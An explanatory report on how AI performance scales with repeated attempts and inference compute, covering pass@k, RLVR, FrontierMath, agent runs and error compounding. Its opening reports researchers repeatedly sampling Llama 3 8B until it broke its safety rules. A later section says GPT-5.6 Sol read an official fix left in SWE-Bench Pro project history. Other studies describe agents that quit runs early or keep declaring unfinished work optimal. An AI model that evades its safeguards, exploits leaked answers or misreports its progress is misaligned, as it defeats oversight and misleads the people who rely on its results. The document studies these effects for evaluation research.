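With repeated attempts, the average failure rate can fall faster than any power law. This happened when researchers tried to get Llama 3 8B to break its safety rules. They succeeded on every prompt within the budget, and no group of very resistant prompts slowed the decline.

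Because α depends on the distribution of success rates, researchers can estimate α by fitting that distribution instead of extending the coverage curve. On synthetic data, this gave equally accurate forecasts with 100 to 10,000 times less compute. But the forecast can't show whether some problems are impossible for the model. Bay and Yearick prove that coverage approaches 100% minus the share of problems with a success rate of zero. The Beta distribution assumes that this share is zero, so any curve fitted with it will eventually approach 100%. If 2% of the mixed problems in the table were impossible, about 24% would remain unsolved after 100 attempts instead of 22.5%, a difference too small for most experiments to detect.

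### Zero and practically zero

A model that gives every text some probability would eventually reach full coverage, but a chance can be above zero and still be hopeless. (Many systems also discard the least likely tokens, which makes some texts truly impossible.)

Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) includes a simple example. If a solution takes 10 steps and the model gets each one right half the time, an attempt succeeds about once in 1,024, and 709 attempts give an even chance of success. If the solution takes 100 steps, the success rate is about 10^−30. Even at 1,000 tokens per attempt, a system that writes as fast as OpenAI's 10,000 Navier–Stokes agents would need about 10^20 years to make 10^30 attempts, which is billions of times the age of the universe.

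A thousand times more compute would make no practical difference to that problem, but a more accurate model would. At 95% accuracy per step, the 100-step solution succeeds about once in 170 attempts. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) uses this reasoning to explain how training can produce what look like new abilities. It calls the exponential decay in success rate a "Multiplicative Barrier" and argues that models overcome it by getting better at steps they can already do.

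No experiment can distinguish a success rate of zero from one that is small enough. After n failures in a row, we can rule out (with 95% confidence) only success rates above about 3/n. Even 10,000 failures on a contest problem are compatible with a success rate of 1 in 3,400.

### Does reinforcement learning narrow a model's reach?

Developers train most reasoning models using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model makes several attempts at each training problem, an automatic check marks them right or wrong, and training makes the right ones more likely. This raises accuracy, but it could also stop the model from producing rarer solutions.

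*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models trained with reinforcement learning to their base models in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models had higher pass@k when k was small, but the base models overtook them when k was large. The base models could also already produce the trained models' lines of reasoning. Yue and colleagues concluded that the base model sets the limit on what the trained model can do.

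Invented numbers show how the curves can cross:

| Share of problems | Success rate before training | Success rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 50% | 95% |
| 20% | 1% | 10% |
| 20% | 1% | 0% |
| 5% | 0% | 1% |
| 15% | 0% | 0% |
| **Pass@1** | 20% | 40% |
| **Pass@1,000** | 80% | 65% |

Training doubles accuracy on a single attempt but lowers coverage after 1,000 attempts by 15 points. That drop is a net figure, since training also brings 5% of the problems within reach for the first time.

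*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) reports this combination in real training runs. Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training, including problems from a benchmark outside the training data. Overall pass@256 didn't rise, because the model stopped solving a larger number of other problems. Restricting the training updates to one subset of problems raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

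But failing 256 times doesn't show that a problem was out of reach. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts will fail all 256 about 77% of the time, and a second set of 256 attempts would solve it 23% of the time without any training. The gains count as new ability only if they are larger than chance would produce.

The losses matter most to people who plan to use a lot of inference-time compute, because further sampling helps much more on a problem the model solves once in 500 attempts than on one it solves on most attempts. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) therefore recommends counting the problems that the base model solved and the trained model lost. It tests a training method that protects rare correct answers, and most of that method's advantage came from losing fewer such problems.

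Standard training struggles to teach a model to solve new problems because, as *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains, a problem on which every sampled attempt fails provides no successful reasoning to reinforce. If the model makes eight attempts at a problem that it solves once in 1,000, the chance of at least one success is 0.8%. As its title suggests, the paper proposes a curriculum, which generally means moving from easier problems to harder ones so that the model keeps finding some solutions to learn from.

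*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that RLVR changed which outputs models favored, but not how they internally represented errors in arithmetic. That fits Yue and colleagues' conclusion about where the trained model's abilities come from. It doesn't show that the trained model can't reach new answers, because raising the accuracy of each step from 50% to 95% could turn a problem the model almost never solves into one it usually solves, without adding any new skill.

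The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a consensus between the two sides that reinforcement learning mainly sharpens a model's choices on problems it can already solve, but may produce new behavior on problems just beyond them. It also reports that learning from a stronger model's solutions did raise coverage in the experiments by Yue and colleagues. Developers who want to extend a model's reach therefore have options besides reinforcement learning, and a user with a good verifier can keep the base model alongside the trained one. In the invented example, dividing a large budget between the two versions would solve 85% of the problems, more than either alone.

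### How much of FrontierMath was reachable in 2025

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated how many problems in its FrontierMath benchmark the models of the time could solve given unlimited attempts. It used the 290 problems in Tiers 1 to 3, which range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level. The answers are typically large integers or complicated expressions, so lucky guesses are unlikely.

GPT-5 solved 29% of the problems in one run and 46% in at least one of 32 runs. The gain from each doubling of the number of runs shrank, from 5.4 points to 4.5, 3.3, 2.1 and 1.5. Epoch AI extrapolated this to a limit below 50%. It also had GPT-5 try ten randomly chosen unsolved problems another 100 times each, and GPT-5 solved none of them.

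Adding all the other runs Epoch AI had on file, by models from several developers, raised the total to 165 problems, or 57%. Most of these models solved the same problems, but ChatGPT Agent solved 14 that no other system had, probably because only it had a web search tool. Epoch AI estimated that the whole group could solve at most 70%, even with a generous allowance for further runs of every model.

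Errors in the benchmark accounted for part of that limit. In May 2026 Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that a review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that most of the flags appeared to be valid. The corrected version released in June addressed errors in 42% of problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026). The 2025 estimate had allowed for an error rate of 10%. If a third of the 290 problems could not be scored as solved, about 193 were left, and the pooled models had already solved 85% of those.

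The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Fable 5 scored 87% on the corrected Tiers 1 to 3 in June 2026, far above the 70% that Epoch AI had thought possible for all the 2025 models together. But if those models could already solve about 85% of the problems that had no errors, Fable 5 may mostly be more reliable on problems that were already within reach.

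Tier 4, which contains research-level problems, gives clearer evidence that later models could solve new ones:

| Model | Attempts per problem | Tier 4 score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | 1 | 13% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 2 | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 1 | 31% |
| GPT-5.4 | 10 | 38% |
| Claude Fable 5 (corrected version) | 1 | 88% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1 | 98% |

The GPT-5 Pro scores come from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 problems, including four that no model had solved before. GPT-5.4's score, from Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, counts a problem as solved if any of ten runs succeeded. The 98% score, from September 2026, comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement. Even if a third of the original Tier 4 problems were impossible, GPT-5.4 would have solved only 57% of the rest in ten runs, so correcting the errors can't account for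 the whole increase to 98%.

GPT-5 leveled off, and 100 further attempts at each of ten unsolved problems solved none of them. But within a year, its successors were solving research-level problems that earlier models had failed to solve. A plateau in one model's coverage is therefore weak evidence of where the next model's will be. The curves that Ruiloba Portilla found to flatten in each release period also shifted upward over time.

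### The unit distance problem at different budgets

Benchmark curves mix many problems, so they don't show how extra compute affects a single hard one. OpenAI made one of the few measurements of this effect in May 2026, after an internal model solved a famous geometry problem. The problem is to find the maximum number of pairs among n points in a plane that can be exactly one unit apart. In 1946 Paul Erdős conjectured that this maximum grows only slightly faster than n. The model disproved this by constructing arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) such pairs for a fixed δ above zero. Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, later showed that δ can be 0.014.

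OpenAI (2026) then measured how often its models solved the problem with different amounts of test-time compute. According to Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough played to AI’s strengths*, the internal model succeeded only half the time, even at the largest token budget. That is a high rate for a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for nearly 80 years. If the runs are independent, seven would give about a 99% chance of at least one success. A single failed run at full budget would therefore not have shown that the problem was out of the model's reach.

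The curve covers only one problem, and OpenAI drew it because the model had already solved that problem. The model had attempted a collection of Erdős problems, and curves for the ones it failed might have stayed at zero at every budget. The success rate was 50% at the largest budget, and the curve doesn't show whether a larger budget would have raised it further.

Weaker models were also close to a solution. Understanding AI reports that Xiao Ma, a mathematician at the University of Michigan, got GPT-5.5 to disprove the conjecture by giving it a small hint. In *Stellar Colosseum* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro worked on the problem without internet access in a system that carried partial results and failed attempts from one round to the next. After 15 rounds, it produced a 22-page draft with the same central structure as OpenAI's solution.

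A hint helps by removing part of the search. Suppose a model faces 1,000 approaches that look equally promising and succeeds half the time if it takes the right one. Its success rate is about 1 in 2,000 without a hint and 1 in 2 with a hint that identifies the right approach. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), Tim Gowers discusses using hints to measure the complexity of a proof, but notes that this measure leaves out the time needed to explore the possible sequences of hints. For the unit distance conjecture, one of the most useful hints may have been that it was false, since most mathematicians had believed it was true.

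A related result required less help. After the unit distance proof, four mathematicians disproved the sum-product conjecture for the real numbers, which concerns how few distinct sums and products a set of numbers can have at the same time. *Autonomous disproofs of the sum-product conjecture over ℝ with GPT-5.5 Pro* (2026) concludes that GPT-5.5 Pro, which was public before their proof, could have found a disproof on its own without complex scaffolding.

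### Repeated attempts at 68 open problems

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested models on 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026. Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose them for their interest and apparent difficulty. A model had to prove or disprove each one in Lean, which rules out lucky guesses. With one attempt per conjecture and a budget of $300, GPT-6 Astra solved two. The other four models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, solved none.

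Adamczewski and Bloom then had Astra make further attempts, with larger budgets and various set-ups. They used over $220,000 of compute in all, compared with about $20,000 for the benchmark run.

| Conjecture | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| #74 | 6 of 6 | $47–$271 |
| #126 | 4 of 4 | $154–$249 |
| #1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| #548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| #571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
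| 56 others | 0 of 172 | – |

Astra solved two conjectures on every attempt and three on some attempts, while all 172 attempts at the rest failed. This is the uneven spread of success rates that produces a power law. For the two easiest conjectures, a first look suggested that Astra had also found three distinct arguments each, among six disproofs of #74 and four proofs of #126.

Astra may still be able to solve the other 56 conjectures. It attempted each about three times, and if it can solve a conjecture one time in three, it would fail all three attempts 30% of the time. Other systems soon solved more of the conjectures. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) page listed 17 as solved by 29 October, twelve more than Adamczewski and Bloom had reported, and many of the solutions came from OpenAI's October release.

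The tools around a model can also put an answer out of reach. In *h1*, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) ran Gemini 3.1 Pro on another Erdős problem, number 125, in a simple loop that returned Lean's error messages after each edit. All sixteen attempts failed because Lean timed out while checking the work. AlphaProof Nexus, a more elaborate system combining the same model with a specialised prover, solved the problem.

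## Does longer work with feedback avoid the limits on sampling?

The false-positive bound, the limit on voting and the power law for coverage describe repeated draws from a source that doesn't change. They don't cover an agent that revises its work after reading an error message, because each failure can raise the agent's chance of success, lower it or leave it unchanged.

### How much a failure can teach

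Suppose someone has to guess the four-digit code of a lock. Independent random guesses take 10,000 tries on average, and the chance of opening the lock within that many is 63%. Keeping a list of failed codes guarantees success within 10,000 tries and halves the average to about 5,000. If the lock also showed which digits were right, ten tries would always be enough, about a thousandth of the average for random guessing, because trying 0000, 1111 and so on reveals every digit.

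More generally, let p₁ be the chance that the first attempt succeeds, p₂ the chance that the second does if the first failed, and so on. The chance that k attempts all fail is

(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₖ).

An agent that starts with a 1% chance of success and doubles it after every failure has an 82% chance of succeeding within seven attempts, compared with 7% if the chance stays at 1%. If an agent starts at 20% and halves its chance after every failure, its total chance of success stays below 35% however many attempts it makes, while with independent attempts at 20% it would approach 100%. So feedback can remove a limit, but an agent that gets stuck on a bad idea has a limit that independent sampling doesn't.

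### Long runs against fresh attempts

In *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning*, Dong and Shigida (2026) gave models a budget of up to $2 for each of 216 problems from the programming contest site Codeforces. One system wrote independent solutions, another ran a single agent that could execute and debug its code, and a third split the budget among three agent runs. The first system solved the most problems, both per dollar and per call to the model.

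When a language model reviewed the agents' failures, the most common problem it found was an algorithm that was too slow. Some agents also kept making small changes to a wrong approach. An agent can learn from an error message that its program is too slow, but rarely which algorithm would be faster.

For a large fixed budget, Dong and Shigida show that the best method to repeat is the one with the highest value of

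−ln(1 − p) / c,

where p is its chance of success and c its cost. Suppose an agent run costs $1 and succeeds 60% of the time, while a single answer costs 5 cents and succeeds 10% of the time. The agent scores 0.92 and the single answer 2.1. Twenty single answers also cost $1, and at least one is right 88% of the time. This comparison relies on the contest's judge to pick out the right program. Without such a judge, the agent would have the advantage of having tested the one program it returns.

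One long run does better than several shorter ones when the work accumulates. *Infrathon* (2026) had agents speed up AI software and compared one long run with the best of two or four shorter runs that used the same GPU-hours in total. The long run won nine of 12 comparisons, including all four that involved whole systems. GPT-6 Astra did better with the long run on all six tasks, and all three losses were with Claude. On the smallest components, the best of four short runs matched the long run.

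Agents can also run out of useful things to do. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, had a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters work on 12 automatically scored tasks. On one of them, the average score was 52.0 after 6 hours and 52.7 after 12. Two agents that worked for 6 hours and shared notes used the same total agent time as one agent working for 12, and raised the average by 5.4 points.

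*Stateless Language Agents* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes a more extreme case. Several agents tried to speed up a GPU program. They made their last improvement after 231 million tokens, but the run continued to a billion. The agents kept declaring their solutions optimal, and in 98% of the last 1,500 sessions they used no tools. Restarting them didn't help, because each agent resumed the conversation in which it had decided to stop. The paper also cites work by Liu and colleagues on sessions of up to 100 million tokens. Those agents at first improved faster than independent sampling would, but fell below it as the sessions grew longer.

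Zhang and colleagues' system stores solutions and test results outside the agents' conversations. Each agent starts with an empty context and receives only the information needed for its next experiment. On four large software tasks, the system trailed the best competing method at 175 million tokens but led on all four at 700 million. Each method ran only once per task, but the results suggest that some plateaus come from what is in an agent's context rather than from the model's limits.

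Some agents stop early. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 665 runs on research-engineering tasks with time limits of 2 to 12 hours. In 66% of them, the agent ended the run itself, typically after about a third of the time allowed. Agents tended to stop just after submitting work, whether or not it had improved their score. Other runs by the same model on the same task, with similar scores at that point, later gained another 4.8 points on average. Early stopping explained 28% of the late flattening in the curve of score against time, so most of the flattening came from slower progress by agents still working.

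An agent trained for long tasks can keep improving for longer. In *AREX-2* (2026), such an agent received a score after each submission and averaged 54.4 points after one hour, 65.9 after two and 70.7 after five. DeepSeek-V4-Pro stopped improving after two hours, at 44.7. But the trained agent's gains also shrank, from 11.5 points for the first doubling of time to under 4 per doubling after that.

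Wang and colleagues combined fresh attempts with shared work by dividing 100 agents into ten separate teams of ten and keeping the best team's result. If scores are roughly normal, the best of 100 results should be about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of ten about 1.54. On one task, single agents averaged 52.1 with a standard deviation of 11.8, so the best of 100 should score about 82. Teams averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5, so the best of ten should score about 92. The teams' measured advantage was slightly larger than this predicted gap of about 10 points.

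Ten teams of ten beat 100 separate agents on 10 of the 12 tasks. On a math formalization task where single agents rarely got far, the teams scored 54.8 out of 100 and the separate agents scored 19.0. Wang and colleagues also compared ten teams of ten with one team of 100 on four tasks, and the ten teams scored 8% to 30% higher. The single team's score fell on all four tasks as it grew from 64 agents to 100.

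### Can thinking add information?

One objection to longer reasoning is that a model reading only its own output learns nothing new about the world. Information theory has a precise version of this, the data-processing inequality. Let Y be the right answer, X everything the model starts with (its parameters and the prompt), and Z the text it writes. If Z depends on Y only through X, then

I(Y; Z) ≤ I(Y; X),

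where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Thinking therefore can't tell a model more about the answer than its parameters and prompt already contain.

For many problems, though, they already contain enough information to determine the answer. The number 8,051 has exactly two prime factors, 83 and 97, and finding them requires no further facts. A proof likewise follows from its axioms, however hard it is to find. Solving such problems takes more computation, and the inequality doesn't limit how much that can help because it doesn't account for the work of getting from X to Y.

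Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, ran an experiment that separates the two. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word, then a list of words whose numbers the models had to look up and add. The prompt contained all the information and the full plan, so extra tokens couldn't help by supplying missing facts. When DeepSeek-V3 had to answer directly, it failed within a few steps. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning version, could do over 100, and GPT-5 managed 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy, though these models also differed in their training. Taking a majority vote over parallel answers increased the number of steps only slightly.

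Thinking doesn't help a person open the lock, because nothing they know determines its code. Many practical questions also depend partly on information that thinking can't supply. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, asked models to predict grades from several features, some of them misleading. When they reasoned for longer, some models moved from sensible assumptions to relying on features that sounded relevant but weren't. Showing them a few examples with the true grades largely fixed this.

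Feedback can give an agent the result of a computation or a new fact. When an agent runs a program on known inputs, it gets a result it could in principle have worked out itself. When it measures how fast the program runs on a real machine, or looks something up, it learns a fact that was not in its context.

Such facts can make it look as if more thinking helped. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) found in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* that some software tasks in SWE-Bench Pro came with a project history that contained the official fix. GPT-5.6 Sol read the fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra-high effort. When they removed the history and restricted internet access, the model's success rate at extra-high effort fell from 77.3% to 59.1%.

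### How errors compound

A long task gives an agent more chances to go wrong. If each step succeeds with probability p and one mistake ruins the task, t steps succeed with probability p^t. The number of steps an agent can complete with probability s is therefore about

ln s / ln p.

| Reliability per step | Chance of completing 100 steps | Steps completed with a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | 7 |
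| 99% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 6,931 |

Cutting a model's error rate per step by a factor of ten lets it finish tasks about ten times as long. Sinha and colleagues point out that a test of single steps would hide this, since raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point. Progress can therefore seem to slow on short questions while the tasks a model can finish get much longer.

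The formula assumes that the error rate stays constant, but Sinha and colleagues found that it can rise as a task goes on. Without reasoning, Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first step of the adding task but had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 steps. Part of the cause was that the model could see its own earlier mistakes. The more wrong answers the researchers planted in the conversation, the lower the model's accuracy was at the 100th turn. Larger models had the same weakness, although the largest were nearly perfect when the history contained no errors.

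Reasoning before each answer removed the effect in the Qwen3 models, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Deleting the earlier turns also helped models that didn't reason. This may partly explain why agents with fresh contexts kept improving in the tests by Zhang and colleagues.

The formula also assumes that an agent never repairs a mistake. An agent that gets 99% of steps right, then catches and fixes nine out of ten of its errors, effectively gets 99.9% of steps right. Its chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. If checking a step takes as much compute as doing it, the agent uses twice the compute per step and can complete tasks ten times as long with the same chance of success.

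*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) took this much further with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle of moving a stack of disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, it takes 1,048,575 moves. At 99.9% reliability per move, the chance of getting every move right is about 10^−456. The system sampled several answers for each move, chose among them by vote, and finished without an error.

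Voting works well here because errors on a simple move are mostly independent. If each answer is right 99% of the time, a majority of three is wrong about 0.03% of the time, so three times the compute per move allows a task about 33 times as long. A few moves needed many more votes than the rest, which suggests that the answers to those moves shared errors. Most research problems don't divide into a million small steps that a system can list in advance.

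### The collapse on puzzles

The Tower of Hanoi was already at the centre of a dispute about whether reasoning models have a fundamental limit. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini on four kinds of puzzle, which they made harder by adding pieces. Beyond a certain size, accuracy fell to almost zero. Near that point the models also began to use fewer thinking tokens, though most had plenty left. Giving the models the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi didn't help.

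Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, blames the design of the tests. At about ten tokens per move, listing the moves for 13 disks takes 82,000 tokens, more than the 64,000 that Shojaee and colleagues allowed. But most models failed before nine disks, and eight disks take only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen therefore suggests that models stopped early to keep their answers from getting too long, and quotes an output in which one model gave that reason.

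Compounding errors can explain much of the apparent collapse, even if the model gets no worse at choosing a move. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so with a constant error rate of 1% per move, a model would solve the puzzle 73% of the time with five disks, 8% with eight and 0.6% with nine.

Lawsen also found that several models did very well with 15 disks when asked for a program that prints the moves, rather than the moves themselves, though there were too few trials to measure the success rate precisely. Writing the program shows that a model knows the method, but not that it can write out all 32,767 moves itself, which an agent that can run programs doesn't need to do.

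In another of the puzzles, River Crossing, pairs of people must cross a river under restrictions on who can be left together. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) shows that N pairs can cross in a boat that holds k people if and only if k is at least 4 or N is at most 2k − 1. At most five pairs can therefore cross in a boat for three, and Lawsen objected that Shojaee and colleagues had counted failures on impossible puzzles with six or more pairs.

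That mistake doesn't explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. Compounding errors don't explain it either, since the same model almost always solved a Tower of Hanoi puzzle that takes 31 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the model had seen few examples of larger River Crossing puzzles in training. If so, the model needed better training on the puzzle or feedback on its illegal moves, and longer thinking couldn't easily replace either.

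### When more thinking makes answers worse

Gema and colleagues looked for tasks on which longer reasoning lowers accuracy. In one, the model had to count the fruits in a prompt that mentioned an apple and an orange along with irrelevant statistics or code. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% as it reasoned for longer. It often considered the simple answer and then went back to the irrelevant details.

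The researchers measured the effect in two ways. In one test they told models how much to reason, and in the other they sampled five answers to each question and ranked them by length. The ranking test can mislead, because a model may write more when it is already confused. With five distractions, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30% in the ranking test, but there was no such fall when the researchers told it how much to reason. Opus 4 got worse in both tests, which is better evidence that the extra reasoning itself did harm. The problem didn't appear on standard arithmetic benchmarks.

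The same question arises in everyday use, because companies now offer effort settings for their models. Sun and colleagues tested eight models on four benchmarks and found that models often solved more tasks overall at higher effort but failed some they had solved at lower effort. On 89 command-line tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 76 at high effort and 73 at extra-high effort. The increase in effort let it solve five more tasks, but it failed eight it had solved before.

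Chance alone could produce that result, since each task ran once per setting. If a model has an 80% chance of solving a task at either setting, it will succeed at the lower one and fail at the higher one 16% of the time. In a separate experiment with four runs per task, Sun and colleagues found that such reversals occurred about as often as chance would predict. Their results don't show that higher effort makes any particular task harder.

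The evidence on cost is stronger. On tasks that a model solved at every setting, the highest effort cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. Turning reasoning off didn't always save money. On one benchmark, GPT-5.6 Luna's total cost was more than four times as high without reasoning as with low effort, and it made 21.5 calls per task instead of 5.4.

Sun and colleagues recommend starting at the lowest effort and retrying at the highest only if a check shows that the first attempt failed. Compared with always using the highest effort, this raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate on the command-line tasks from 83.0% to 88.6% and cut its cost by 17.4%. Part of the gain comes from having two attempts and a reliable check, so the result doesn't mean that low effort is better.

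Whether extra effort helps can depend on the model. On 200 questions about physical experiments shown in images, *CaveBench* (2026) found that high effort raised the score of OpenAI's Sol from 59.5% to 74.0% but lowered Gemini's from 15.5% to 8.0%, possibly because more reasoning builds on details that a model has misread. In *LOLPlay* (2026), which tests agents in the video game League of Legends, GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 36 tasks at low effort, 9 at medium and 6 at high. The game runs in real time, so slower responses may have cancelled any benefit from better decisions, though the experiment didn't isolate the effect of delay.

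### Building on wrong answers

A system that combines earlier attempts into a new one can also repeat their mistakes. In the programming tests by Buvanesh and colleagues, rare mistakes spread this way unless the system discarded the lower-scoring answers after each round. Their method of scoring answers in random groups also improved search over partial solutions by up to 10 points.

*Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?* (2026) found that a model combining earlier answers did worse than one starting afresh when all those answers were wrong. On AIME problems, 84.5% of its wrong answers matched one it had seen, compared with 37.1% for the model that had seen none. But showing it pieces of solutions to unrelated problems also lowered its score by about 16 points, so long, unhelpful text in the prompt may cause much of the drop. Either way, a system that can't tell whether its earlier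 work is good may do better to discard it.

### Compute extrapolation

These results leave open whether models can do much compute extrapolation, which means improving at budgets far beyond those used in training. Tillman measures extrapolation from N, a per-task compute level that covers 99% of training compute. Measuring from the largest amount used on any training task would let one unusual task change the result, even though the model would have learned little from it.

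To see how the measure works, suppose a model scores 50% at N and had been gaining 10 points per tenfold increase in compute. At 100 times N, the earlier trend predicts 70%. If the model actually scores 60%, it has made half the predicted gain, so its slope there is 0.5. In Tillman's notation, f is the trend fitted to results below N, C is the compute used, and the slope p satisfies

score at C = f(N) + p[f(C) − f(N)].

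If the score is still 60% at 1,000 times N, the slope has fallen to a third and the extrapolation ceiling is at most 100.

Tillman thinks that early reasoning models such as o1 and DeepSeek-R1 probably had little or no compute extrapolation. Such a model, if trained with at most 100,000 tokens of reasoning per task, would gain little or nothing from a million. Two other results fit this view. The performance of older models levelled off early when AISI raised their token budgets, and the models that Shojaee and colleagues tested used fewer reasoning tokens as puzzles became too hard for them. Neither result is direct evidence, because the researchers didn't know how much compute those models had used per task in training.

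Tillman thinks AI companies began to master compute extrapolation only within the year before November 2026, and perhaps only in some fields. Tillman also expects many systems to have no absolute ceiling, or one at 1,000 to 1,000,000 times N. Nobody outside the companies can check this, because they don't publish N. A model that is still improving at 100 million tokens has extrapolated by only a factor of two if its training tasks ran up to 50 million tokens, but by a factor of a thousand if they stopped at 100,000.

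Systems of many agents make the measurement even harder. A program that gives each agent a short job and a fresh context may use a billion tokens in total without any agent working for longer than it did in training. Its gains would then show that the work divides well, but would be weak evidence of how long a single agent can keep making progress.

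## What evidence would tell a true ceiling from a slow climb

When a model's score levels off at the largest budget anyone has tried, the model may have reached a ceiling, or it may still be improving too slowly for the experiment to detect. The difference matters to anyone deciding whether to pay for ten times as much compute, but a curve of score against budget rarely shows which is true.

### Two curves that look the same for a thousand attempts

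Suppose that after k attempts at each problem, one model leaves a share k^(−0.3) of a benchmark unsolved. That share keeps falling toward zero, so the model has no ceiling. Another model leaves

0.02 + 0.98·k^(−0.315).

It can never solve 2% of the problems, so its ceiling is 98%.

| Attempts | Unsolved, no ceiling | Unsolved, 98% ceiling | Share of these solved by ten times the attempts, no ceiling | Same, 98% ceiling |
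|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50.1% | 49.4% | 50% | 49% |
| 100 | 25.1% | 25.0% | 50% | 47% |
| 1,000 | 12.6% | 13.1% | 50% | 44% |
| 10,000 | 6.3% | 7.4% | 50% | 38% |
| 100,000 | 3.2% | 4.6% | 50% | 29% |
| 1 million | 1.6% | 3.3% | 50% | 20% |
| 100 million | 0.4% | 2.3% | 50% | 7% |

Up to 1,000 attempts, the curves are never more than 0.7 points apart. At 1,000 attempts, a benchmark would need about 16,000 problems for the gap to reach two standard errors, even if the researcher already knew both formulas.

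The last two columns suggest a better test, which is to look only at the problems still unsolved. Each tenfold increase in attempts solves half of them if there is no ceiling, but the share solved falls toward zero if there is one. Going from 100,000 to 1 million attempts per problem on about 23 unsolved problems would be enough to show the difference, but the 21 million extra attempts would cost about $830,000 at Anthropic's price and 1,000 output tokens each.

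A curve can also flatten sharply without a ceiling. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) points out that the unsolved share may be the sum of a large term that shrinks quickly and a small one that shrinks slowly. Suppose the unsolved share after k attempts is 0.95·k^(−0.5) + 0.05·k^(−0.1). The slow term is 5% of the total at one attempt and 93% at a million. Extending the fast term alone would predict that 0.1% of problems remain unsolved at a million attempts, but the full formula gives 1.4%. From there, ten times the attempts would solve 24% of the remaining problems, close to the 20% for the model with a ceiling.

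Published sweeps are too small for such fine distinctions. On FrontierMath, McFadyen and colleagues made 60 runs per model and condition, and their limit for a flat curve was a slope of one point per tenfold increase in budget. A single new success in the last doubling of the budget would have meant a slope of 5.5 points, so "flat" there means that no run first succeeded in that doubling. Zero new successes in 60 runs are compatible, with 95% confidence, with a slope of up to about 16 points per tenfold increase, which is steeper than the benchmark's average gain.

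### More problems don't replace more attempts

To save money, researchers often sample a few attempts at each of many problems and extrapolate to larger numbers of attempts. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (Singh and Singh, 2026) proves that n attempts per problem generally can't determine coverage beyond n attempts, however many problems the benchmark has.

Suppose a model makes one attempt at each of a million problems and solves half of them. It may have a 50% chance on every problem, in which case two attempts each would solve 75%. Or it may always solve half the problems and never the rest, so that more attempts add nothing. A second attempt at every problem would distinguish these two cases, but some other pairs of cases give the same results until the third attempt.

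The unsolved share after k attempts is the average of (1 − p)^k, where p is the success rate on each problem. Expanding this gives the averages of p, p² and so on up to p^k, but from n attempts per problem we can estimate only those up to p^n. The same success counts are therefore compatible with a range of forecasts for k greater than n, from a pessimistic one in which some problems have a success rate of exactly zero, which is a ceiling, to an optimistic one in which no problem does.

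Singh and Singh used the 10,000 attempts per problem that Brown and colleagues had released to measure the width of the range. They asked what someone could have concluded about 1,000 attempts per problem from only 16 or 64, if they had unlimited problems with the same mix of difficulty.

| Model and test | Unsolved after 1,000 attempts | Range allowed by 16 attempts | Range allowed by 64 attempts |
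|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, MATH | 6.7% | 0.09%–16.8% | 6.6%–6.8% |
| Llama-3-70B, MATH | 3.1% | 0.003%–7.6% | 3.1%–3.2% |
| Llama-3-70B, GSM8K | 0.2% | 0.2%–0.5% | 0.2% |
| Llama-3-70B, programming contests | 71.3% | 50.3%–77.5% | 71.3% |

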